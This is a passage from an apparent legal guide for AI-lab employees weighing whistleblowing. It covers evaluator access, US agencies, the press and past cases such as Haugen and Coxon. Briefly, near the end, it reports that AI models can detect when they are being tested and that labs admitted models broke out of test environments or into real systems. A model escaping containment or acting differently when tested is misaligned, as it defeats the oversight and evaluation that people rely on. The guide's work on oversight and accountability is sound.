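All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In a letter of 8 October, the researchers urged the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

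OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company referred to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, denied firing them for raising concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

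Outsiders can't settle the dispute from this information. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, which might be serious. The researchers' explanations are specific, but the researchers have an obvious interest in the outcome, and some of the messages may no longer exist. In their 29 October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They set a 13 November deadline for answers and asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

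### Get permission to speak to evaluators in writing

Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much can turn on the limits of a permission. An employee may have permission to discuss an incident with METR, but it may be unclear whether that includes a contractor whom METR hired, a related subject such as model design, or a conversation on Signal. Before speaking to an evaluator, the engineer should ask the company to settle these points in writing:

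- the people and organisations the engineer may speak to, including contractors
- the subjects and documents the engineer may discuss, and any that are off limits
- the apps or systems to use, and whether to keep the messages
- who can approve an exception, and when the permission ends

"You can talk to METR about the incident" leaves most of this open. A much clearer permission would be "Until 30 November, you may discuss the July incident logs with METR's staff and contractors, but only on company Slack." The engineer should record who gave the permission, and when, in the log at home.

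Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice", but a company investigating a leak may see them as concealment, and an employee can't produce a deleted message to show it was harmless. A channel the company has approved is safer for work with an evaluator.

If the company asks to see a personal phone, the engineer should ask for time to call a lawyer first. California Labor Code section 980 generally stops employers from demanding access to personal messages and accounts, but it has an exception for messages reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The phone may also contain privileged messages. Refusing outright could lead to discipline.

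### External evaluators as recipients

An external evaluator may understand a failed test better than a regulator would, and may be able to publish its findings. But evaluators are not among the recipients that SB 53 or section 1102.5 recognises, and the federal trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to them. Telling an evaluator about the test without the company's permission could therefore be a breach of contract with no whistleblower protection.

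The evaluators' terms differ from company to company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Anthropic has also told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture, so an employee there still needs to know the exceptions.

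OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who expects a private talk with Apollo may therefore be identified to the company. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

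According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees may therefore help most by telling Apollo where to look, so that it can find the evidence itself.

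Korbak objected that auditors need real employee-level access, and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Sam Altman's September promise to provide it. OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with auditors. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, which would help employees speak freely. The interviews would not give them legal protection unless the company also agreed in writing not to punish them for what they said.

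In version A, suppose the company asks an evaluator to check its safety report and approves the engineer as a contact. The engineer can truthfully say that test 3 failed on 3 November and point to the results page, if the permission covers that test. If it doesn't, the engineer should ask the company to extend it, or take the concern to a recipient the law recognises. In version B, the evaluator could repeat the test and judge whether the safeguards work, but could not stop the release. The engineer should still send a separate report to the manager, because a conversation with an evaluator may not count as a protected disclosure, even if the company arranged it.

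## Reporting to authorities in the United States

Suppose that in version A the engineer sent the internal report on 20 November and received no reply by the 25 November deadline. The engineer could now go to a public authority. Several American authorities might take the report, but none supervises frontier AI as a whole.

To choose an authority, the engineer needs to know whether it has power over the company's conduct, whether it can act on a danger when nobody has broken a law, how well it protects a source's identity, and whether it will reply. No authority does well on all four. The SEC, for example, has strong rules on confidentiality but no power over a dangerous release unless it misleads investors. The engineer needs to check legal protection separately, because a statute may protect the engineer for reporting to an office that can't act on the report.

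### California's attorney general

The California attorney general is the natural recipient for version A, because only that office can sue for civil penalties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). These penalties can reach $1 million per violation and cover false statements about catastrophic risk, missing transparency reports, unreported incidents, and a company's failure to follow its own framework.

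These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one with revenue of, say, $300 million could break the ban on false statements without facing a penalty under the act. The attorney general might still use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them.

Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the office refers calls to the government authority that should review them, so the engineer may end up dealing with a different agency. Labor Code section 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but doesn't cover confidentiality after that. A lawyer can avoid this problem by writing to the office without naming the engineer.

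SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to acknowledge a report, investigate it or reply. An engineer who needs an answer before a release should give the release date in the report's first paragraph.

The attorney general is a weaker choice for version B. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. The act protects an engineer who warns the attorney general about a bioweapons danger, but it doesn't give the office the power to stop the release. State lawyers could argue that the release is an "unfair" business practice, but that argument might fail.

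### California's Office of Emergency Services

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. SB 53 requires the reporting system to cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

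A failed test is usually not a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The portal therefore doesn't fit either version of the invented case. It would suit an engineer who learns that a model escaped control and injured someone and that the company never reported it.

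Even then, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 also doesn't list the office among the recipients to whom employees can report danger with protection, so the engineer should write to the attorney general as well, or instead.

From 1 January 2027, both California offices must publish annual summaries of the reports they have reviewed. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many AI employees have reported to either office.

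### New York's attorney general

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). She invited reports from any worker with relevant inside knowledge and didn't name a company or an investigation (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Workers can send complaints anonymously through her office's whistleblower portal.

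The portal has existed since October 2019. At its launch, users had to download Tor, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2019). After filing a complaint, they received a unique code that let them return and exchange messages with the office. The office claimed that no other American government agency then let whistleblowers send documents this way (Orrick, *New York launches online whistleblower submission system*, 2019). These descriptions date from 2019, so users should check the current instructions. They should also keep the code somewhere safe, because without it they may be unable to answer the investigators' questions.

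James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November. It is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will also provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November the office was still looking for lawyers for the unit, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), so a complaint sent in December may reach a unit with very few people.

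The unit's main powers will come from the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, James will be able to sue large frontier developers over missing reports, and over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their frameworks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also comply with their published safety plans, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This requirement could help someone in version B if the release breaks the plan.

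A different state office, DIGIT, will register developers and oversee their incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Its registration portal is for companies, so a whistleblower should use the attorney general's portal.

The RAISE Act may not cover a false statement that a company published in November 2026. If the company leaves page 14 online or repeats the claim after 1 January, the case becomes easier, so the engineer should note the date. Until then, James must rely on older laws. Mondaq lists a state law on data security, the federal law against hacking, and her general authority to act against illegal conduct. The hacking law would suit a report that a company's AI agents had broken into someone else's computers. According to The Legal 500, a few states have sued or are considering suing over such intrusions, mainly under consumer protection laws.

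The engineer in California can send a complaint to New York, but it may not be a protected disclosure. SB 53 protects reports of danger made to "the Attorney General", which almost certainly means California's. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations to any "government or law enforcement agency" and doesn't say that the agency must be Californian, but a lawyer should confirm that it covers reports to New York before the engineer relies on it.

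### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can act in version A only if the false safety report misled investors. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto says AI employees can report a "discrepancy between public statements and internal reality" to the SEC. The firm also lists underlying safety concerns, which is too broad unless those concerns have some connection to investors.

The firm suggests checking whether a private company has filed a Form D, the notice of a private sale of shares. The form is normally due within 15 days of the first sale and appears on EDGAR. It gives the date of the first sale and the amount raised, so an engineer can use it to check whether the company sold shares after it published page 14. If the company last raised money in the spring, a false report from November is unlikely to have misled the investors who bought shares then.

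A private company's claims about its AI can lead to charges. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping start-up. They alleged that he told investors the company's AI completed purchases automatically, when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

A whistleblower can submit a tip through the SEC's website or on paper using Form TCR. The whistleblower describes what happened, when, and how they know. Someone who wants an award must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. If they also want to stay anonymous, they sign a copy for their lawyer, who checks their identity, keeps the signed copy and files the tip without the name. They must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays them. Someone without a lawyer can send an anonymous tip, but can't get an award for it. The tip should be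 in writing, because a phone call to SEC staff isn't enough for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The penalties against Monolith Resources and Foot Locker were each under $250,000, so neither would have qualified for an award by itself. SB 53 offers no awards, and a civil penalty that California collects under it doesn't count towards an SEC award.

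The order of reports can affect an award, because the SEC pays only for information that someone volunteers. If a congressional committee, a federal agency or a state attorney general has already questioned the engineer about page 14 as part of an investigation, a later tip may not qualify. Employees whose main job is compliance or internal audit often have to report internally and wait 120 days before they can qualify. An evaluation engineer is probably not in that group, but someone who checks whether the company follows its safety framework might be.

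The SEC confirms that it has received an online tip and gives the tip a number. The whistleblower may then hear nothing for years, because the agency keeps its investigations confidential and doesn't normally say whether it has opened one.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It accepts reports through an online form and doesn't resolve them individually, but adds them to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. For a complicated AI concern, a lawyer's letter to the relevant FTC staff is more likely than the form to reach someone who understands it. The FTC doesn't pay whistleblower awards, and the act it enforces doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation, so the engineer would have to rely on California law.

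Version A could be deception if customers relied on the safety report when deciding to buy the model. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of making false claims about what the scanners could detect. The settlement banned such claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts, but the company paid no fine.

The FTC may also be able to act in version B, because a practice can be unfair even if the company tells the truth. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test fits a dangerous release better than anything in securities law. But most victims of a pathogen would not be the company's customers, and the FTC would have to show that injury is likely, not just possible. In early 2026, the Institute for Law &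 AI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### Shane Jones's 2024 letter

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, took a concern about an AI product to the FTC before any American law dealt specifically with AI whistleblowers. In late 2023 he began testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, in his own time. He found that ordinary prompts could produce violent and sexual images, including images of teenagers with assault rifles. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. When he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove it, and he did.

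In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. On 6 March he wrote to the chair of the FTC and to Microsoft's board. He asked the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

Many of the images were offensive but lawful, so the case resembles version B. The request about the rating brought the case closer to the FTC's powers, because a misleading age rating may deceive parents. Jones also described behaviour that anyone with the product could reproduce, so FTC staff could check his claim in an afternoon and he didn't need to reveal a test result or an internal document. An engineer whose evidence exists only in an unreleased model's test records doesn't have this advantage.

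Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days. AIWI credits Jones with prompting this change and drawing attention from the FTC and the Senate, and reports that he still works at Microsoft. No FTC enforcement action is publicly known to have resulted from his letter. CNBC published his findings the day he sent it, so press coverage probably explains Microsoft's quick response better than anything the agency did.

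### Members and committees of Congress

Congress is an attractive option for version B because a member can take an interest in a danger without identifying a broken law. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents and testimony. Individual members, especially those in the minority, can usually only write letters and ask questions. Neither committees nor individual members can fine a company or block a release.

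Protection is less consistent for a report to Congress than for one to an agency:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly covers reports to any member or committee, but probably doesn't apply while the engineer's employer is private.
- New York's section 740 counts Congress as a public body, along with its individual members and their employees. The engineer's New York colleague could therefore be protected when speaking to a senator's aide.
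- California's section 1102.5 protects someone who gives information to a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A committee that has opened an inquiry fits this description well. A single representative who has not is a much less certain recipient.
- SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" and doesn't define the term. A court might decide that it includes Congress, or that it means only agencies.

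The engineer could reduce this risk by first sending the concern to California's attorney general and then asking a lawyer whether to approach Congress. If the company fired the engineer, it might still claim the less protected letter was the reason.

Congressional offices often promise confidentiality, but whether they keep it depends largely on their own practices. Members can read a document aloud in a debate, and the Constitution protects them from being sued for it. Before giving the staff any details, the engineer's lawyer should agree terms with them, including who else may see the report and whether the staff may contact the company. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so a lawyer writing in December should also ask who will handle the matter after the committees change.

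### What to put in a first report

The first paragraph of the report should explain the problem clearly enough for an investigator who has never heard of the company's tests. The engineer should then state what they saw personally, which law the conduct may break, where the evidence is, and what they don't know. They should also mention any approaching deadline, such as a release or the automatic deletion of records.

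In version A, the engineer's lawyer might send California's attorney general this statement, without a name:

> I test AI models for dangerous capabilities at [company]. I believe the company has made a false statement about catastrophic risk. According to page 14 of its public safety report, its newest model passed test 3, which checks whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. I ran that test on 3 November 2026 and the model failed. The result is in the entry for that date on the team's results page, which keeps an edit history. I asked for an explanation inside the company on 20 November and have not received one. I don't know whether anyone repeated the test, or whether page 14 describes a later version of the model. I am giving you this in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code. I am a covered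 employee under section 1107 of the Labor Code. Please contact me only through my lawyer.

The words "in confidence" and "solely" match the conditions for federal trade secret immunity. The statement leaves out the prompts and the score, which the investigator can ask for later. Like the internal report, it doesn't mention R.

The SEC would need the same facts and an account of how they affected investors. The engineer might add:

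> The company's Form D gives 16 November as the date of its first sale of shares. At a staff meeting on 18 November, the head of finance said the buyers had received the safety report. I don't know who read page 14 or whether it affected their decisions. I believe the failed test would have mattered to them, because it could delay the release or expose the company to lawsuits.

Without this paragraph, SEC staff might see only a dispute about biology. If the engineer doesn't know whether investors saw the report, the tip should say so and give the dates of the share sale and the publication. The SEC can ask the company what it sent to buyers, but is less likely to do so based on a guess.

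A lawyer may suggest sending both reports on the same day, because questions from California's investigators could affect an award if they came before the SEC tip. The SEC's 120-day rule for people who report internally first would give the engineer until 20 March 2027, but waiting that long would be unwise because it would delay Dodd-Frank's protection.

### Who can act in version B

Suppose the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company reports this honestly, and its framework permits the release. California's attorney general can receive the warning, and SB 53 probably protects the engineer who sends it, but the office may have no violation to pursue. The Office of Emergency Services can read the warning but has no incident to review. The SEC could also consider it but would probably take no action, because the company has told its investors the truth. New York's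 attorney general asked for information about "dangerous" conduct, not only illegal conduct, but would also need a law to enforce.

The FTC arguably has the power to act, and Congress can ask questions without needing that power. The attorney general can also pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and the engineer can ask for this in the report. Passing it on might help if, for instance, public health officials need to prepare, even though they can't stop the company.

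If the release turns out to break the company's framework after all, California's attorney general does have something to enforce.

### How an agency can expose its source

Journalists, competitors and the company itself can request government records. SB 53 exempts both covered employees' reports and critical safety incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that officials will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, perhaps after redacting what companies call trade secrets. Another state exemption, for complaints to the attorney general, may help employees who aren't covered by SB 53. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that could identify a confidential source, and it doesn't apply to Congress.

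Sharing between offices is harder to control. When California officials pass on an employee's report, SB 53 requires them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include the employee's identity, although the act protects it in the attorney general's annual summaries. The engineer's lawyer should therefore ask the office in writing to remove the engineer's name and any identifying details before sharing the report.

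A lawsuit could also reveal the whistleblower's identity. The SEC generally may not reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, but it may when it has to disclose the information to a defendant in a public case. Other agencies can often keep an informant's name secret in court, though a judge may order them to reveal it if the company needs it for a fair defence. If the engineer is the only person who can explain the failed test, the agency may also want them to testify.

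The content of the report is still the thing most likely to expose the engineer. If an investigator asks the company for "the 3 November result of test 3", managers will suspect the few people who saw it. The engineer can tell the investigator exactly where the result is and suggest that the agency request the results of every dangerous-capability test from October and November. The broader request would include the right result without pointing so clearly to the person who ran that test. But it will do little to hide who went to the agency if the engineer has already complained to a manager.

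### What is known about results

In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is about one award for every 230 tips. This isn't a success rate, because most awards that year were for tips from earlier years, and a tip can stop a fraud without leading to the $1 million in sanctions needed for an award. Still, the hope of an award is a poor basis for an engineer's decision about reporting.

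There is much less information about AI insiders. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements has led to no publicly known action. AIWI lists it among the events that led OpenAI to cancel the agreements, but OpenAI had announced that change before the whistleblowers' lawyers submitted the complaint. AIWI also notes that five senators demanded information from Sam Altman about OpenAI's safety work, and that William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither of these responses from Congress was an enforcement action.

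Agencies keep their sources secret, so an AI employee may have prompted a case without the public knowing. The known cases therefore can't show how often reports succeed, but they suggest that the engineer should not expect an agency to intervene before a release only weeks away.

### The authorities compared

| Authority | Power in version A | Power in version B | Protection of identity | Likely reply |
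|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Strong against a large developer, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Weak, unless the release breaks the company's framework or another law | A lawyer can withhold the name; covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests | No deadline |
| California Office of Emergency Services | None that clearly applies | None, unless a critical safety incident has happened | Confidential portal; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | No duty to review a report from the public |
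| New York attorney general | General powers now; specific powers over large developers from January 2027 | Weak, unless the release breaks a law | Anonymous portal with two-way messages | Possible through the portal, but no known deadline |
| SEC | Strong if the company misled investors | None if investors know the truth | Anonymous filing, through a lawyer if the person wants an award; strong rules with an exception for public cases | A confirmation, then often silence |
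| FTC | Possible if the company misled customers | Arguable, as an unfair practice | Can withhold a confidential source's identity from records requests | Doesn't resolve individual complaints |
| Congress | Questions, hearings and demands for documents | The same, with no need for a violation | Depends mainly on the office's own practice | Varies by office |

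## Speaking to journalists and to the public

In version B, the engineer may find that no American authority can stop the release. A journalist can't stop it either, but a news story can make the company answer to customers, investors and its own staff the same day. However, the engineer usually gives up legal protection by going to the press.

### Why American law protects this route least

American whistleblower statutes for private companies usually list who can receive a protected report, and journalists are rarely on the list. The leading decision concerns two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reports. In 2007 they complained repeatedly to managers about pressure to give good ratings. Neumann then talked to a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter who had turned up at his home. Tides sent the reporter work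 emails and internal documents after a poor performance review. Boeing fired both men for giving out company information.

The auditors relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a federal agency. They argued that a news story may eventually lead to this, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists' legal rights. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (Silverman, 2011) because it would protect disclosures to almost anyone. Congress could have written "any disclosure", as it did in the law for federal employees.

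The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*. The auditors had also complained to managers, who are among the recipients the act recognises, but those complaints did not protect their later disclosures to the newspaper.

Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't cover the engineer's privately held employer, but California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 likewise protect reports to certain government recipients and people inside the company, but not to journalists. The engineer shouldn't expect a court to treat a newspaper interview as a report to California's attorney general, even if the attorney general reads it. The First Amendment doesn't help against a private employer, because it restrains only the government.

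Silverman explained that Congress meant to protect disclosures to people who can act on them. That reasoning fits version A well but is weaker in version B, where the recipients the law recognises may have no power over the release. European and British law do protect some public disclosures, under strict conditions.

### Agree the terms before saying anything

Reporters use a few standard terms for how they may use what a source tells them. The Associated Press, a news agency, publishes definitions close to these:

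| Term | What the reporter may publish | How the engineer might appear |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Everything, with the source's name | "said [name], who tests models at the company" |
| On background | The information, with an agreed description of the source | "said a person familiar with the company's testing" |
| Deep background | The information, without attributing it to any source | No mention of a source |
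| Off the record | Nothing from this conversation | Not at all |

Reporters don't all use these terms in the same way. Some treat an off-the-record remark as a lead that they may confirm elsewhere, for instance. The engineer should therefore spell out the arrangement:

> I'd like to agree terms before I tell you anything. You may publish what I say, but describe me only as "a person familiar with the company's testing". Please don't mention my job, team or office, and don't repeat my exact words to the company. Do you agree?

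The engineer should then wait for a clear yes before sharing any information. Writing "off the record" at the top of an email doesn't bind a reporter who hasn't agreed to it, and a reporter has no duty to agree after hearing the information.

Terms such as "off the record" control only what the reporter publishes. Telling a journalist a trade secret on those terms still discloses it to an outsider, so it can breach a non-disclosure agreement even if no story appears.

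### What a reporter can promise

A reporter can promise to withhold a source's name, describe the source in agreed terms, read quotations back and warn the source before publication, but usually can't promise that the story will run or control its date or headline.

Editors also have a say in whether a source stays anonymous. The Associated Press requires a news manager to know who an anonymous source is. In 1982 reporters at two Minnesota newspapers promised confidentiality to Dan Cohen, a political consultant, but their editors decided that readers should know who he was, and both papers named him. He lost his job the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually won $200,000. The engineer should ask whether an editor has approved the terms.

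A court may also try to find out the source's name. California's constitution protects journalists from being held in contempt for refusing to reveal a source, but there is no general federal statute like it. A reporter can promise to resist a court order but can't guarantee success. The protection belongs to the journalist, so if the company sues, its lawyers can still ask the engineer under oath who spoke to the newspaper, and the conversation with the reporter isn't privileged.

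### How a company works out who talked

Boeing suspected a leak before the newspaper published anything. It monitored the two auditors' work computers and email accounts and found their contact with the reporter. When Boeing interviewed them, both admitted the contact. An investigation can also include personal phones, as OpenAI's did in September 2026.

A reporter can expose a source by accident. Careful reporters ask the company for comment before publishing, and a precise question can point to the source, as an investigator's request can. Documents can reveal even more. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept, whose reporters showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. Six people had, and only Winner had been in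 email contact with the site from a work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. An engineer with no classified information doesn't face the same charge, but a company can also compare who accessed a document with who contacted the reporter.

The engineer can ask the reporter to leave out dates, scores and distinctive phrases, and to put broad questions to the company.

### How newsrooms take documents

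Large newsrooms publish a tips page listing ways to reach them, usually including Signal, post and SecureDrop. SecureDrop is a submission system maintained by the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation. The source opens it in the Tor browser, sends a message or file, and receives a random codename, which they use to log back in and read replies. Journalists open the files on a computer kept offline. The source should get the SecureDrop address from the newsroom's own site, using a personal device away from the office network.

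SecureDrop hides where a file came from, but the file may still contain identifying details, such as the author's name, a printer's marks or wording that the company changed slightly for each reader. The employer's logs may also show who opened it.

The New York Times asks on its tips page for documentation or evidence of a specific problem and warns that a hunch is not a tip. But the engineer has the least legal right to share the evidence a newspaper most wants. Copying the test report is risky even if only a lawyer receives it, and the trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. The engineer can safely send public documents, such as the company's safety report and framework, with the relevant pages marked.

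### Choosing a reporter

The engineer should read several of a reporter's earlier stories about AI. Good signs are that the reporter distinguishes a failed test from a real attack, explains what the company disputes, and corrects mistakes openly. A reporter who predicts disaster from every test result could make a careful concern easy to dismiss.

A reporter's past stories show how well they protect sources. Calling a source "an engineer on the six-person biosecurity team" almost identifies them, while "a person familiar with the matter" reveals little. A potential whistleblower can ask how the reporter stores notes, who else will learn their name, and what the reporter did the last time a company tried to identify a source. A lawyer can contact the reporter first without naming the client, and The Signals Network can help with media contacts.

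A news outlet's financial ties to AI companies are also worth checking. Dugan's Wall Street Journal story *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* disclosed that the paper's owner has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. The Journal still published the most detailed account of OpenAI's dismissals, so such a tie is a reason to ask a newspaper questions but not to rule it out.

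### Arguing with public facts

An insider can join the public debate without revealing anything confidential. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* recounts that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in The New York Times about its reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that advertising built on people's private conversations could create incentives to manipulate users. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and criticised the industry's safety culture. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, points to the published report on Astra as a likely reason for Robinson's view. Because that report is public, Robinson could discuss his concerns about it without leaking a test result.

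If the engineer says, "Page 14 says the model failed test 3, and I think a filter is an inadequate response," they are using a public fact, provided page 14 does say that. Saying "I got around the filter in an afternoon" reveals a confidential one. "I can't discuss the filter, but I wouldn't rely on it" isn't much safer, because readers may treat an insider's hint as confirmation of a secret.

Using public facts avoids most of the trade secret problem, but it doesn't make the speech a protected disclosure. California Labor Code sections 1101 and 1102 bar employers from controlling employees' political activities, which may help someone who campaigns for an AI safety bill. It is less clear that they cover criticism of the employer's own product. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over working conditions, sometimes even when they speak to the press, but a model's danger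 to the public usually isn't a working condition. A non-disparagement agreement may forbid the criticism altogether. A false accusation, such as calling an executive a liar without proof, can lead to a defamation claim.

### Frances Haugen, 2021

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in May 2021. She gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, while her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid filed complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled investors. The newspaper's series, which began on 13 September, included research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Facebook said that she had misrepresented its work.

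On 27 September Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. The newspaper series probably sped up that decision, although 44 attorneys general had already asked the company in May to drop the plan. State attorneys general opened an investigation in November, and dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, in 2023. No SEC action on her complaints is publicly known.

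Haugen went to the SEC, Congress and a newspaper. She had a basis for claiming protection under the whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley for her disclosures to the SEC and Congress, because Facebook was publicly traded. The newspaper brought pressure more quickly than either of them could, but under *Tides*, the provision did not protect her disclosure to it. A Facebook executive told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for coming to the Senate, but that assurance did not cover her disclosure to the newspaper.

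Haugen copied so many documents that she risked a claim like the one General Dynamics won against Mary Cafasso. Facebook isn't known to have sued her, but another company might. She told The New York Times that she had money from cryptocurrency, which most employees can't count on.

### Jacob Coxon, 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He released no documents and mainly gave his own judgement that the race to build more powerful systems was dangerous, along with general observations, such as that models can now detect when someone is testing them. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to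 beat its competitors but feared it would come under pressure to do so.

A warning like Coxon's discloses little that an investigator could check, but his was still influential, partly because people with more information agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development should slow down (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Zvi calls Coxon the tipping point, but two of these companies had recently admitted that their models had broken out of test environments or into real systems, so his post wasn't the only source of pressure.

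On 5 October, Jacob Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned of subpoenas. Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after a report. Publicity gave elected officials an occasion to question companies they don't regulate. New York's section 740 treats an elected local council as a public body, so a New York employee may be protected for telling the council something that would not be protected if posted on X. Testimony at an open hearing must still leave out trade secrets.

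Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He gave up a salary and possible wealth, but Anthropic could no longer fire him, and he had no vested shares for it to threaten. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

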